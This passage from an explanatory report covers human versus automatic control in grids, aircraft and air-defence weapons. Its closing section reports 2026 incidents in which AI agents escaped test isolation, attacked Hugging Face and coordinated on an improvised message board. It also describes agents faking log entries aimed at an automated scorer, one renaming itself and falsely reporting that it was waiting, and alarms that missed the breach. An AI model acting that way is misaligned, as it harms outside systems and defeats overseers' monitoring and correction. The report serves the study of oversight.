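| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, losing 928 megawatts. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:22 | Protection systems disconnect the alternating-current lines to Morocco and France. |
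| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects, and the blackout is complete. |

The grid collapsed 27 seconds after generation in Granada disconnected. Positive feedback caused the collapse. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and less power flowed along the lines. Both effects raised the voltage, which made other plants disconnect.

During these seconds, automatic protection at the French border kept the collapse from spreading into the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding also worked as designed, but it was the wrong response to high voltage. Cutting off customers removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power and lightened the load on the lines, so the voltage rose further. But according to Bialek, the investigation found that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian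 Blackout* (2026) reports the panel's finding that more inertia would not have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of Europe either.

Overvoltage protection, which disconnects a plant before high voltage damages its equipment, did more harm. Until 12:33:18, transmission voltages in Spain were below the 435 kilovolts that plants on the main grid had to tolerate, but plants were already disconnecting. The panel found that many had settings that were too strict or otherwise unsuited to the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that some disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief rise in voltage pass. Like the trading firms that stopped buying shares in May 2010, each plant was protecting itself, but its disconnection raised the voltage for the rest.

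The controls that should have lowered the voltage were weak or slow. Wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. If a plant absorbed 20 units at full output, it absorbed 10 at half output, even if the voltage was rising and the grid needed 30. The equipment could have responded to voltage directly, as it does in Portugal, but Spanish rules didn't require this.

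Conventional power stations had to help control the voltage, but several fell short of the reactive power the rules required and faced no financial penalty. Shunt reactors could have helped too, but about 42 percent of their capacity was still disconnected at 12:32, and dispatchers had to switch them on by hand, which took longer than the collapse. In France, according to Bialek, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly.

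### What the grid operators could have done earlier

Nobody could have diagnosed the problem and stopped it in the 22 seconds between the Granada trip and the loss of synchronism. Before the trip, there was little warning because voltages were within limits. The grid was still in an acceptable state, but it had probably left its safe set, the states from which the controls actually available could keep it acceptable.

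In the ten minutes after the second swing, dispatchers connected some shunt reactors, and ENTSO-E found that this helped to steady the voltage until 12:32. They might have connected more, but they had switched reactors off minutes earlier because the swings had made the voltage too low, and they couldn't be sure the swings were over. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that the swings kept returning that morning and concludes that the measures against them addressed the symptoms but not the cause.

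People had better opportunities to intervene before that day's emergency. Only ten conventional power stations were available to control voltage, fewer than usual, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants are. The grid operator had called on another plant, but it didn't connect in time. Red Eléctrica (2025), the operator's own account, acknowledges that its daily planning always assumed that every generator would meet its obligations. A more cautious plan would have assumed that some would fall short, as nuclear analysts assume that operators will be slow. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

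Earlier still, regulators could have required wind and solar plants to respond to voltage. UKERC notes that the operator had already identified this gap and was waiting for regulatory approval to close it. The operator therefore needed at least as long as the approval process to fix the problem.

ENTSO-E (2016) had already advised European countries to require equipment to tolerate high voltage for long enough that the grid operator could act. A plant that disconnects instantly gives the operator no time to do so. The panel recommends checking protection settings, switching shunt reactors automatically and having generators respond to voltage wherever possible. All three measures would improve the automatic systems without requiring dispatchers to act faster.

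### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Warnings don't help an unconscious pilot, so the US Air Force and its partners developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which steers the aircraft away from the ground without the pilot's help.

The system compares the aircraft's position and speed with a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if recovery began at that moment, allowing for errors in the map and the measurements. When that path comes too close to the ground, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot then resumes control.

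Mark Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, lists the design requirements in order of priority in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a presentation from 2009:

1. Do no harm. The system acts only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing crashes comes last among the system's priorities because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an unexpected pull-up could ruin an attack or put the aircraft in another's path. Pilots who often experienced this would probably turn the system off and lose its protection. The design paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, also ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

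An automatic recovery system interferes less with the pilot if it waits until the last moment to act. Suppose a diving jet loses 200 metres of height a second and needs 600 metres to pull out. The system can start the recovery a little above 600 metres. A warning to a pilot who needs three seconds to respond would have to sound 600 metres higher, so it would also sound for pilots who already intended to pull out between those two heights. Because the automatic system can wait longer, there is hardly any doubt that the pilot needs help by the time it acts.

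In flight tests, the engineers measured the safety margin in seconds instead of metres, because a height that is safe in a shallow dive may be fatal in a steep one. The margin was how much later the recovery could have started and still succeeded. Test crews began with a margin of at least four seconds and gradually reduced it to no less than 1.5, stopping sooner if they became uncomfortable.

Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override the system. A disoriented pilot can also press a control to start the recovery. The override makes sense because a conscious pilot may know something that isn't on the map, and an unconscious pilot won't interrupt the recovery.

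The Air Force began installing the system across its F-16 fleet in 2014, and it reached the F-35 in 2019. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. One of them, a foreign pilot training in Arizona in May 2016, lost consciousness during a manoeuvre, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The laboratory has an interest in the system's reputation, and a count of saves omits the crashes it failed to prevent. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes looks more like a projection than a result. Still, a case like the one in Arizona is strong evidence, because a pilot who had lost consciousness could not be expected to pull up in time.

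### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Airliners carry a different kind of collision protection, called TCAS. Each aircraft's unit tracks other aircraft nearby. When two are about to collide, their units exchange signals and choose opposite directions, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". At the time of the Überlingen accident, the crews flew these manoeuvres themselves, so the system worked only if both crews followed its instructions.

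Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled part of the system that should have warned him. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that the system was calling for a climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the conflicting instructions began, killing all 71 people on board.

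If the controller had said nothing, both crews would probably have followed TCAS and missed each other. His order was reasonable given what he knew, but he gave it just as TCAS, a faster system, was about to take over, and it cancelled the coordination between the two aircraft. To intervene safely, he would have needed to act earlier.

German investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had descended against the TCAS instruction, but also that the rules for conflicts between TCAS and a controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, which it treated as an additional aid, while Western airlines generally trained their pilots to follow TCAS. Either priority might have prevented the collision if both crews and the controller had shared it and acted on it, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the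 other crew followed TCAS.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once pilots report the instruction, controllers must not try to change their flight path until the conflict is over. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its instructions when one pilot did the opposite of what TCAS instructed.

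### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

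On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was wrong by about 21 degrees, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally. The captain could stop each movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released it. He countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, and the aircraft soon crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading set off the same function on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

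The pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut off the electric motor moving the tail. A crew had used them to save the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the false reading also caused warnings about speed and height that pointed to other problems. To use the switches, the pilots first had to work out that the tail was the problem. The Ethiopian crew used them, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air apparently kept them from turning the wheel that moved the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

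Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it within about four seconds. A US congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond when the false reading also set off other alarms. A nuclear analyst would not have relied on people to act in the first moments of a confusing fault.

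The revised MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each episode of high readings, and it can no longer move the tail farther than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the control column.

### Conditions for safe automatic protection

MCAS and Auto GCAS both move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's approval, so that alone can't explain why MCAS crashed aircraft and Auto GCAS saved them. Part of the difference is how they handle doubtful data. Auto GCAS checks its own measurements and is meant to do nothing if they seem unreliable. The original MCAS acted on one sensor without comparing it with a second that could have contradicted it, so having the second sensor didn't help.

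Engineers must also be able to measure the quantity, and it must be closely tied to the harm. Height above terrain and grid frequency are good examples. Spanish wind and solar plants could measure voltage, but they absorbed reactive power according to their output rather than the voltage.

When a system has a known safe state, automatic controls can move it there before anyone has diagnosed the problem. A jet that is about to hit a hill can nearly always climb safely, whatever distracted its pilot. A reactor can shut down safely as long as cooling continues. A solar plant can also disconnect safely, but if hundreds disconnect at once, they can bring down the grid, which has no safe off state. Engineers therefore have to check whether a response is safe for the whole system when many devices respond the same way at once.

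Whether the person or the automatic system should prevail depends on the case. Reactor operators shouldn't be able to stop a safety system that is working correctly, because they are likely to be confused in the first minutes of a fault. Airline pilots must follow TCAS over a controller, since the controller can't see what TCAS has told the two crews. A fighter pilot can overrule Auto GCAS, because a conscious pilot usually knows why he is flying low. People must also be able to apply the rule before harm occurs. The 737 MAX pilots had the formal right to overrule MCAS, but they could do so reliably only after making a diagnosis, and Boeing had given them neither the information nor the time to make it.

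## The record of air-defence weapons

Designers make anti-ship missiles fly fast and low to leave a warship's crew as little time as possible. The crew can't gain time before harm occurs, as reactor designers can by fitting a larger water tank. Since about 1980, navies and armies have therefore used weapons that can fire without anyone approving each shot.

### The seconds between detection and impact

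A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. Engineers estimate how far away the radar can first detect it with a formula that allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the air:

Distance in kilometres = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres

If the radar is 20 metres above the sea and the missile 5 metres, the radar can first detect the missile at 27.6 kilometres. Reflections from the waves can delay detection until the missile is perhaps 10 kilometres away. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least 2 kilometres away to avoid the debris, and its interceptor takes 4 seconds to travel that far.

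| Missile speed | Distance at detection | Seconds to impact | Seconds left to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | 27.6 km | 92 | 81 |
| 700 m/s (about twice the speed of sound) | 27.6 km | 39 | 33 |
| 300 m/s | 10 km | 33 | 23 |
| 700 m/s | 10 km | 14 | 7 |

An operator who needs 30 seconds to notice the missile, identify it and approve a launch would be in time only if the radar detected it at 27.6 kilometres. She would have three seconds to spare against the faster missile, which is not enough for a second attempt if the interceptor missed. Several missiles arriving together would leave her less time for each.

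Last-line defences leave people even less time to intervene. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away in the Red Sea, US officials told CNN. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a mile in about five seconds.

A weapon that waits for a person can also fail by not firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, whose crew realised what was happening only seconds before the first one hit. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired, and 37 sailors died.

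### How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot divide the decision

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires up to 75 rounds a second. In automatic mode, it searches for objects whose speed and course mean they could hit the ship. It then fires at them, tracks its own bullets to correct its aim, and stops when the threat has gone. The crew decides when to switch on this mode and can order the gun to hold fire. But Phalanx doesn't check whether an aircraft is friendly, so people have to keep friendly aircraft out of its way. Its range of a mile or two limits the area they have to keep clear.

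A crew can't foresee everything an automatic gun might fire at. During a missile attack in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody was hurt.

Aegis connects a warship's radar to its long-range missiles. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, describes it in his book *Army of None* (2018). Crews write rules, called "doctrine statements", for how the ship should respond to objects with a particular speed, height, heading or location. In most modes, a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. In the mode called Auto-Special, Aegis launches missiles by itself when an object matches the rules, unless someone stops it. A separate switch with a physical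 key can disable all launches.

These arrangements combine several kinds of control. The doctrine statements are commands given in advance, and they can misclassify an object. The key-operated switch is a constraint, because no missile can launch while it is off, however an object is classified.

Patriot is a land-based system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies objects largely by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode it recommends targets and an operator launches the interceptors, while in automatic mode it launches them itself unless the operator intervenes. Commanders set corridors for friendly aircraft and a general rule of engagement. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at something they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in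 self-defence or on a direct order.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to a summary of the British Ministry of Defence's investigation, published in 2004, the Patriot system had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. They sent a radio query asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly, but the Tornado didn't answer, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

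The investigators found that Patriot's criteria for identifying this type of missile covered models used worldwide and should have been much narrower, to fit the threat from Iraq. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could get only limited information from other units. The investigators also thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

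On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Scharre's account, Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, possibly because of interference between radars. A headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to ready, intending this only as preparation. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the interceptors launched as soon as the launchers were ready and hit White's aircraft.

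In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. Engineers had designed the system for heavy missile attacks, its procedures were largely automatic, and the army trained operators to trust the software. In Iraq it met few enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force estimated that the some 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. At one error per million, three million chances would produce three mistakes, so an error rate that looks negligible in testing can be unacceptable in a crowded sky.

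In the Tornado case, the army formally had direct command, since the crew could have refused to fire. But nearly all the crew's evidence came from the classification they were supposed to check. The problem went beyond ordinary automation bias, because even a sceptical crew had little else to consult. A link to other radars would have helped them more than a clearer reminder that the decision was theirs.

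Setting the criteria in advance also failed, even though the people who set them had years to decide rather than a minute. They prepared Patriot for missiles from many countries, and nobody narrowed the criteria when the army sent it to fight just one country. In the F/A-18 case, putting Patriot in automatic mode and readying the launchers were each reasonable, but the headquarters didn't know that doing both would make the system fire.

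### The Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Less than eight minutes later the captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired at the airliner, which he believed was an attacking F-14 fighter. All 290 people on board died.

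Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's statements with the data Aegis recorded. The airliner was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But members of the crew told Rogers that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. That operator had probably left his equipment directed at the airport, where it picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it, perhaps because it had left 27 minutes late.

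The displays made the mistake about height easier to make because they showed the aircraft's height but not whether it was rising or falling. To work that out, an operator had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. Fogarty concluded that stress and fixation on the expected attack may have led people to distort the data without realising it.

Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the possible threat. He had first planned to shoot at 20 nautical miles but let the aircraft come closer. At about 10 nautical miles, an airliner flying at 380 knots was still some 95 seconds from the ship. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and had enough time to judge, correctly, that it was not a threat.

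Of the cases here, this is the strongest evidence against the idea that direct command is sufficient for control. A senior officer deliberated, waited longer than he had planned and gave an explicit order, but he was wrong about the aircraft. More time might have helped if someone had used it to check the aircraft's height again, but it might also have brought more reports that fitted the attack everyone expected.

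Aegis would not necessarily have done better alone. Its data were correct, but an automatic mode would have applied whatever rules the crew had written. A rule against firing at climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have saved Flight 655, but a rule to fire at anything that approached from Bandar Abbas and didn't answer warnings would have destroyed it. A program could still have checked the crew's reasons. It would have taken well under a second to compare their report that the aircraft was descending with the last few recorded heights and find the contradiction, and the decision would have stayed with Rogers.

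### Whether existing practice has already weakened human control

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less human control*, catalogued the automated and autonomous functions of 28 air-defence systems and analysed several of their best-known failures. According to Bode's summary of the report, decades of developing, testing and using these systems have gradually reduced human control over particular decisions to use force. Bode and Watts argue that future weapons are not the main test of meaningful human control.

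Bode and Watts argue that an operator can control an attack only if she understands how the system selects targets, knows enough about the situation, and can question the system's conclusions. They say automation makes each of these harder because the system is more complex, and the operator has less to do until an emergency and little time to act when one comes. The Patriot crew had a button but did not fully meet any of the three conditions.

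Bode and Watts cite an estimate by two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that 89 states operate air-defence systems. If that many armed forces treat a person with a few seconds to use a veto as being in control, that becomes the accepted meaning of control without anyone having argued for it. Diplomats who later demand human control over new weapons may then get only the limited control that Patriot's operators had.

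The evidence that control is poor is stronger than the evidence that it has declined. A catalogue of functions doesn't show how often operators question a recommendation, and a set of famous failures leaves out the occasions when operators stopped a wrong shot. Older weapons didn't set a high standard either. In July 1943, Allied gunners who aimed and fired their own guns shot down 23 American transport aircraft carrying paratroopers to Sicily. The point about precedent requires only that states accept the present arrangement as good enough, whether or not control was better in the past.

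Bode and Watts also discuss the Ukrainian airliner that an Iranian air-defence unit shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran's investigators reported that the unit had moved and hadn't realigned its radar, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction. The operator couldn't reach his superiors and fired without the approval the rules required. Nothing in the launcher enforced that requirement. A lock that needed a code from headquarters would have been a constraint, but it would also have stopped the unit from defending itself when communications failed.

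### The military reply

Armed forces answer that control doesn't require a considered decision about each shot. An operator can veto an attack, commanders limit where and for how long the weapon operates, and crews train to recognise when it goes wrong. The United States made a similar argument to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote. It argued that an operator who only presses a button reflexively to approve the system's recommendations exercises little judgement, and that people can use automation to carry out their judgements. US officials prefer the word "judgment" to "control" partly because "control" suggests that a weapon needs constant human input.

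The delegation concedes Bode and Watts's point about the button but draws the opposite conclusion, that people should judge earlier. How well that works depends on the weapon's surroundings. Phalanx on a ship in open water threatens only a small area, and very few things that fly fast and directly at a warship are harmless. People can make good judgements in advance there, even though their veto is nearly useless. Patriot covers a far larger volume of airspace, which over Iraq it shared with thousands of friendly flights.

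Training also has limits. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at monitoring a system for long periods and then intervening suddenly. In his view, a crew without real expertise and time to use it has little more control in semi-automatic mode than in automatic mode. The Tornado case is consistent with his argument, but the argument is also a reason to train crews differently, by mixing false alarms with real threats. The 2003 crew had hardly practised dealing with false alarms.

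### Whether on-the-loop control answers the problem

Faster weapons would leave people even less time to intervene. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO-accredited centre on air power, Cowen and Williams (2021) ask what to do about hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and admit that there is no clear answer yet. They use "on the loop" in an unusual sense, to mean that the user controls only the planning of what the automation will do. This is closer to giving orders in advance than to watching the system, ready to intervene.

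They prefer variable autonomy, in which the person's role depends on how much time is available. People should have full control during testing, training and early deployment. After that, the system should generally ask for consent before it acts, because letting it act unless the operator objects encourages her to stop paying attention. The exception is when almost no time is left.

They also say that automation should warn its operator before it fails. An unmanned boat may increase its engine power to hold its position against a strong current, or because seaweed has fouled its propeller. If it compensates without alerting the operator, she learns of the problem only when the engine reaches its limit. The boat should therefore show her that it is compensating and how quickly the deviation is growing. On Patriot, a similar display might show how confident the classification is and whether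 it has been changing.

Cowen and Williams work for a company that designs such systems for the military, and they propose experiments but report no results. Their exception also covers the hardest cases. In the table of missile times, an operator who needs 30 seconds could consent with 81 or 33 seconds left, but the system would have to act automatically with 23 or 7. Variable autonomy can keep people involved whenever time allows, which would have been valuable on the Vincennes. When a missile is detected late, however, the system just follows rules that people wrote beforehand, and Cowen and Williams don't specify how many seconds should trigger the switch to automatic action.

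### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012, and the department last revised it publicly in January 2023. Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that the phrase has no formal definition. US diplomats said in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon, its surroundings and the time available.

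The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone activates it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but a person can intervene while it operates. A crew can change a weapon's category by changing its mode, as when it switches Aegis to Auto-Special.

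Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The 2023 text exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, which are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Exempt weapons may select only materiel targets, not people. The exemption also covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

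Limiting the weapon to materiel targets is sensible, since a missile has no crew, but it relies on the weapon to recognise a missile. In 2003 Patriot mistook the Tornado for a missile, and the interceptors that hit the F/A-18 had been launched at a missile that didn't exist. The limit would not have protected the three people who died.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for still allowing waivers of the senior review and leaving key terms ambiguous. The directive also requires weapons to operate within the time and area their commanders intended, and to stop or request further instructions if they cannot. This is a firmer standard than "appropriate" judgement because testers can measure whether a weapon meets it.

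On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered a new revision within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the revision by early December, three months after the deadline. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". It doesn't specify how quickly the correction must come, so a Patriot that a person could correct only after launch might count as controllable.

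NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine predicts a move towards systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and warns that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement can be true only if "AI" excludes Phalanx in automatic mode. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, however, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft bill in June that would write the human-judgement requirement into law.

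### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Under its 2021 position, the remaining weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on time, area and scale, in places without civilians, and under supervision that allows people to intervene in time. Phalanx on a warship at sea would meet most of these restrictions but could hardly meet the last. Patriot beneath a busy air route would have more difficulty meeting them.

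States have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General asked them to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that, before the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding.

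The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without settling that question. States gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

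Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that seven, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed negotiating them. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can also block whatever the experts recommend in 2028.

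## Incident reports and usage records on AI agents

Phalanx's crew knows what to keep out of its way because the system can do little except search, track and fire, but an AI agent can do almost anything its software tools allow. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that makes this possible, in which a language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model receives the result and plans again.

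### How agents differ from earlier machines

The people who release an agent can't list everything it might do, so they can't set an alarm for every failure. Telukunta and colleagues point out that certifying an ordinary automatic program also certifies its behaviour, but an agent's behaviour depends on what it reads, what it has stored and what other agents have left for it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

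No single quantity shows that an agent has become dangerous in the way that frequency does for a power grid or temperature does for a reactor. An agent stealing data may use no more computing time, send no more messages and cause no more errors than one working properly.

Copies of an agent can also run in parallel and share what they find. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.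 At ten seconds per item, a person would need more than 194 hours to read it all. Stopping one agent would have achieved little once the others had its discoveries.

Unlike a reactor, an agent may change its readings because somebody is checking them. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. In their written reasoning, these agents assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks. About 7 percent of the records contained faked entries. The fakes that the investigators found were small tests aimed at the scorer, not at people, but the investigators might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different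 log from the one the investigators received.

### Four incidents in 2026

In each of the incidents below, agents in testing or training reached computers or services that their developers had not meant them to reach.

| Incident | Agents acted | Developer noticed | Developer stopped it | Developer told others | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to the attack on 20 July | 19–29 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Understanding earlier alerts |
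| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Too late to stop | 10 September | Noticing, then telling |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | Reported a halt to external cyber tests on 31 August | 30 July | Probably noticing |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Unclear, but five days at most |

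Among the cases with firm dates, the Medicare case had the longest delay. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), an unreleased model accessed non-public statistics from Australia's national health insurance system, but no personal health records. OpenAI learned of this in August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review past training incidents. It emailed a publicly listed government address on 10 September.

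The Australian government heard about the access 84 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known for between 10 and 40 of those days. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have been discovered without the email. Only the agency that ran the portal could secure it, and it couldn't start until OpenAI wrote. When a machine harms someone else's system, any delay by the machine's owner in telling the victim adds to the time the victim takes to intervene.

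The Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured. The first breaches dated back to April. They may have gone unnoticed because staff who believe a test has no connection to the outside world have little reason to look for damage there.

OpenAI responded much faster in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run got around a network restriction on 20 September and that OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September the company had published an account and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. New monitoring may have helped, but so may the closer attention people pay in the months after a scandal.

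### How OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack

The test involved in the attack measured how well models could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. But on 8 July the agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

OpenAI's staff had already received several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an internal service had failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed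 the flaws they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents were communicating with one another, or why this mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to spot warnings and to act on them. I think the June decision is the more revealing part, because the responders had the important facts and still judged the run safe to continue. The July repair, like Knight Capital's response to its 2011 trading loss, mainly prevented an exact repeat.

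The alarms also show why it is hard to regulate agents through a single measurement. Network activity set off the June alarm, a service failure led to one in July, and unusual account activity triggered the 19 July alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the test. None of the alarms measured whether agents had entered another company's computers.

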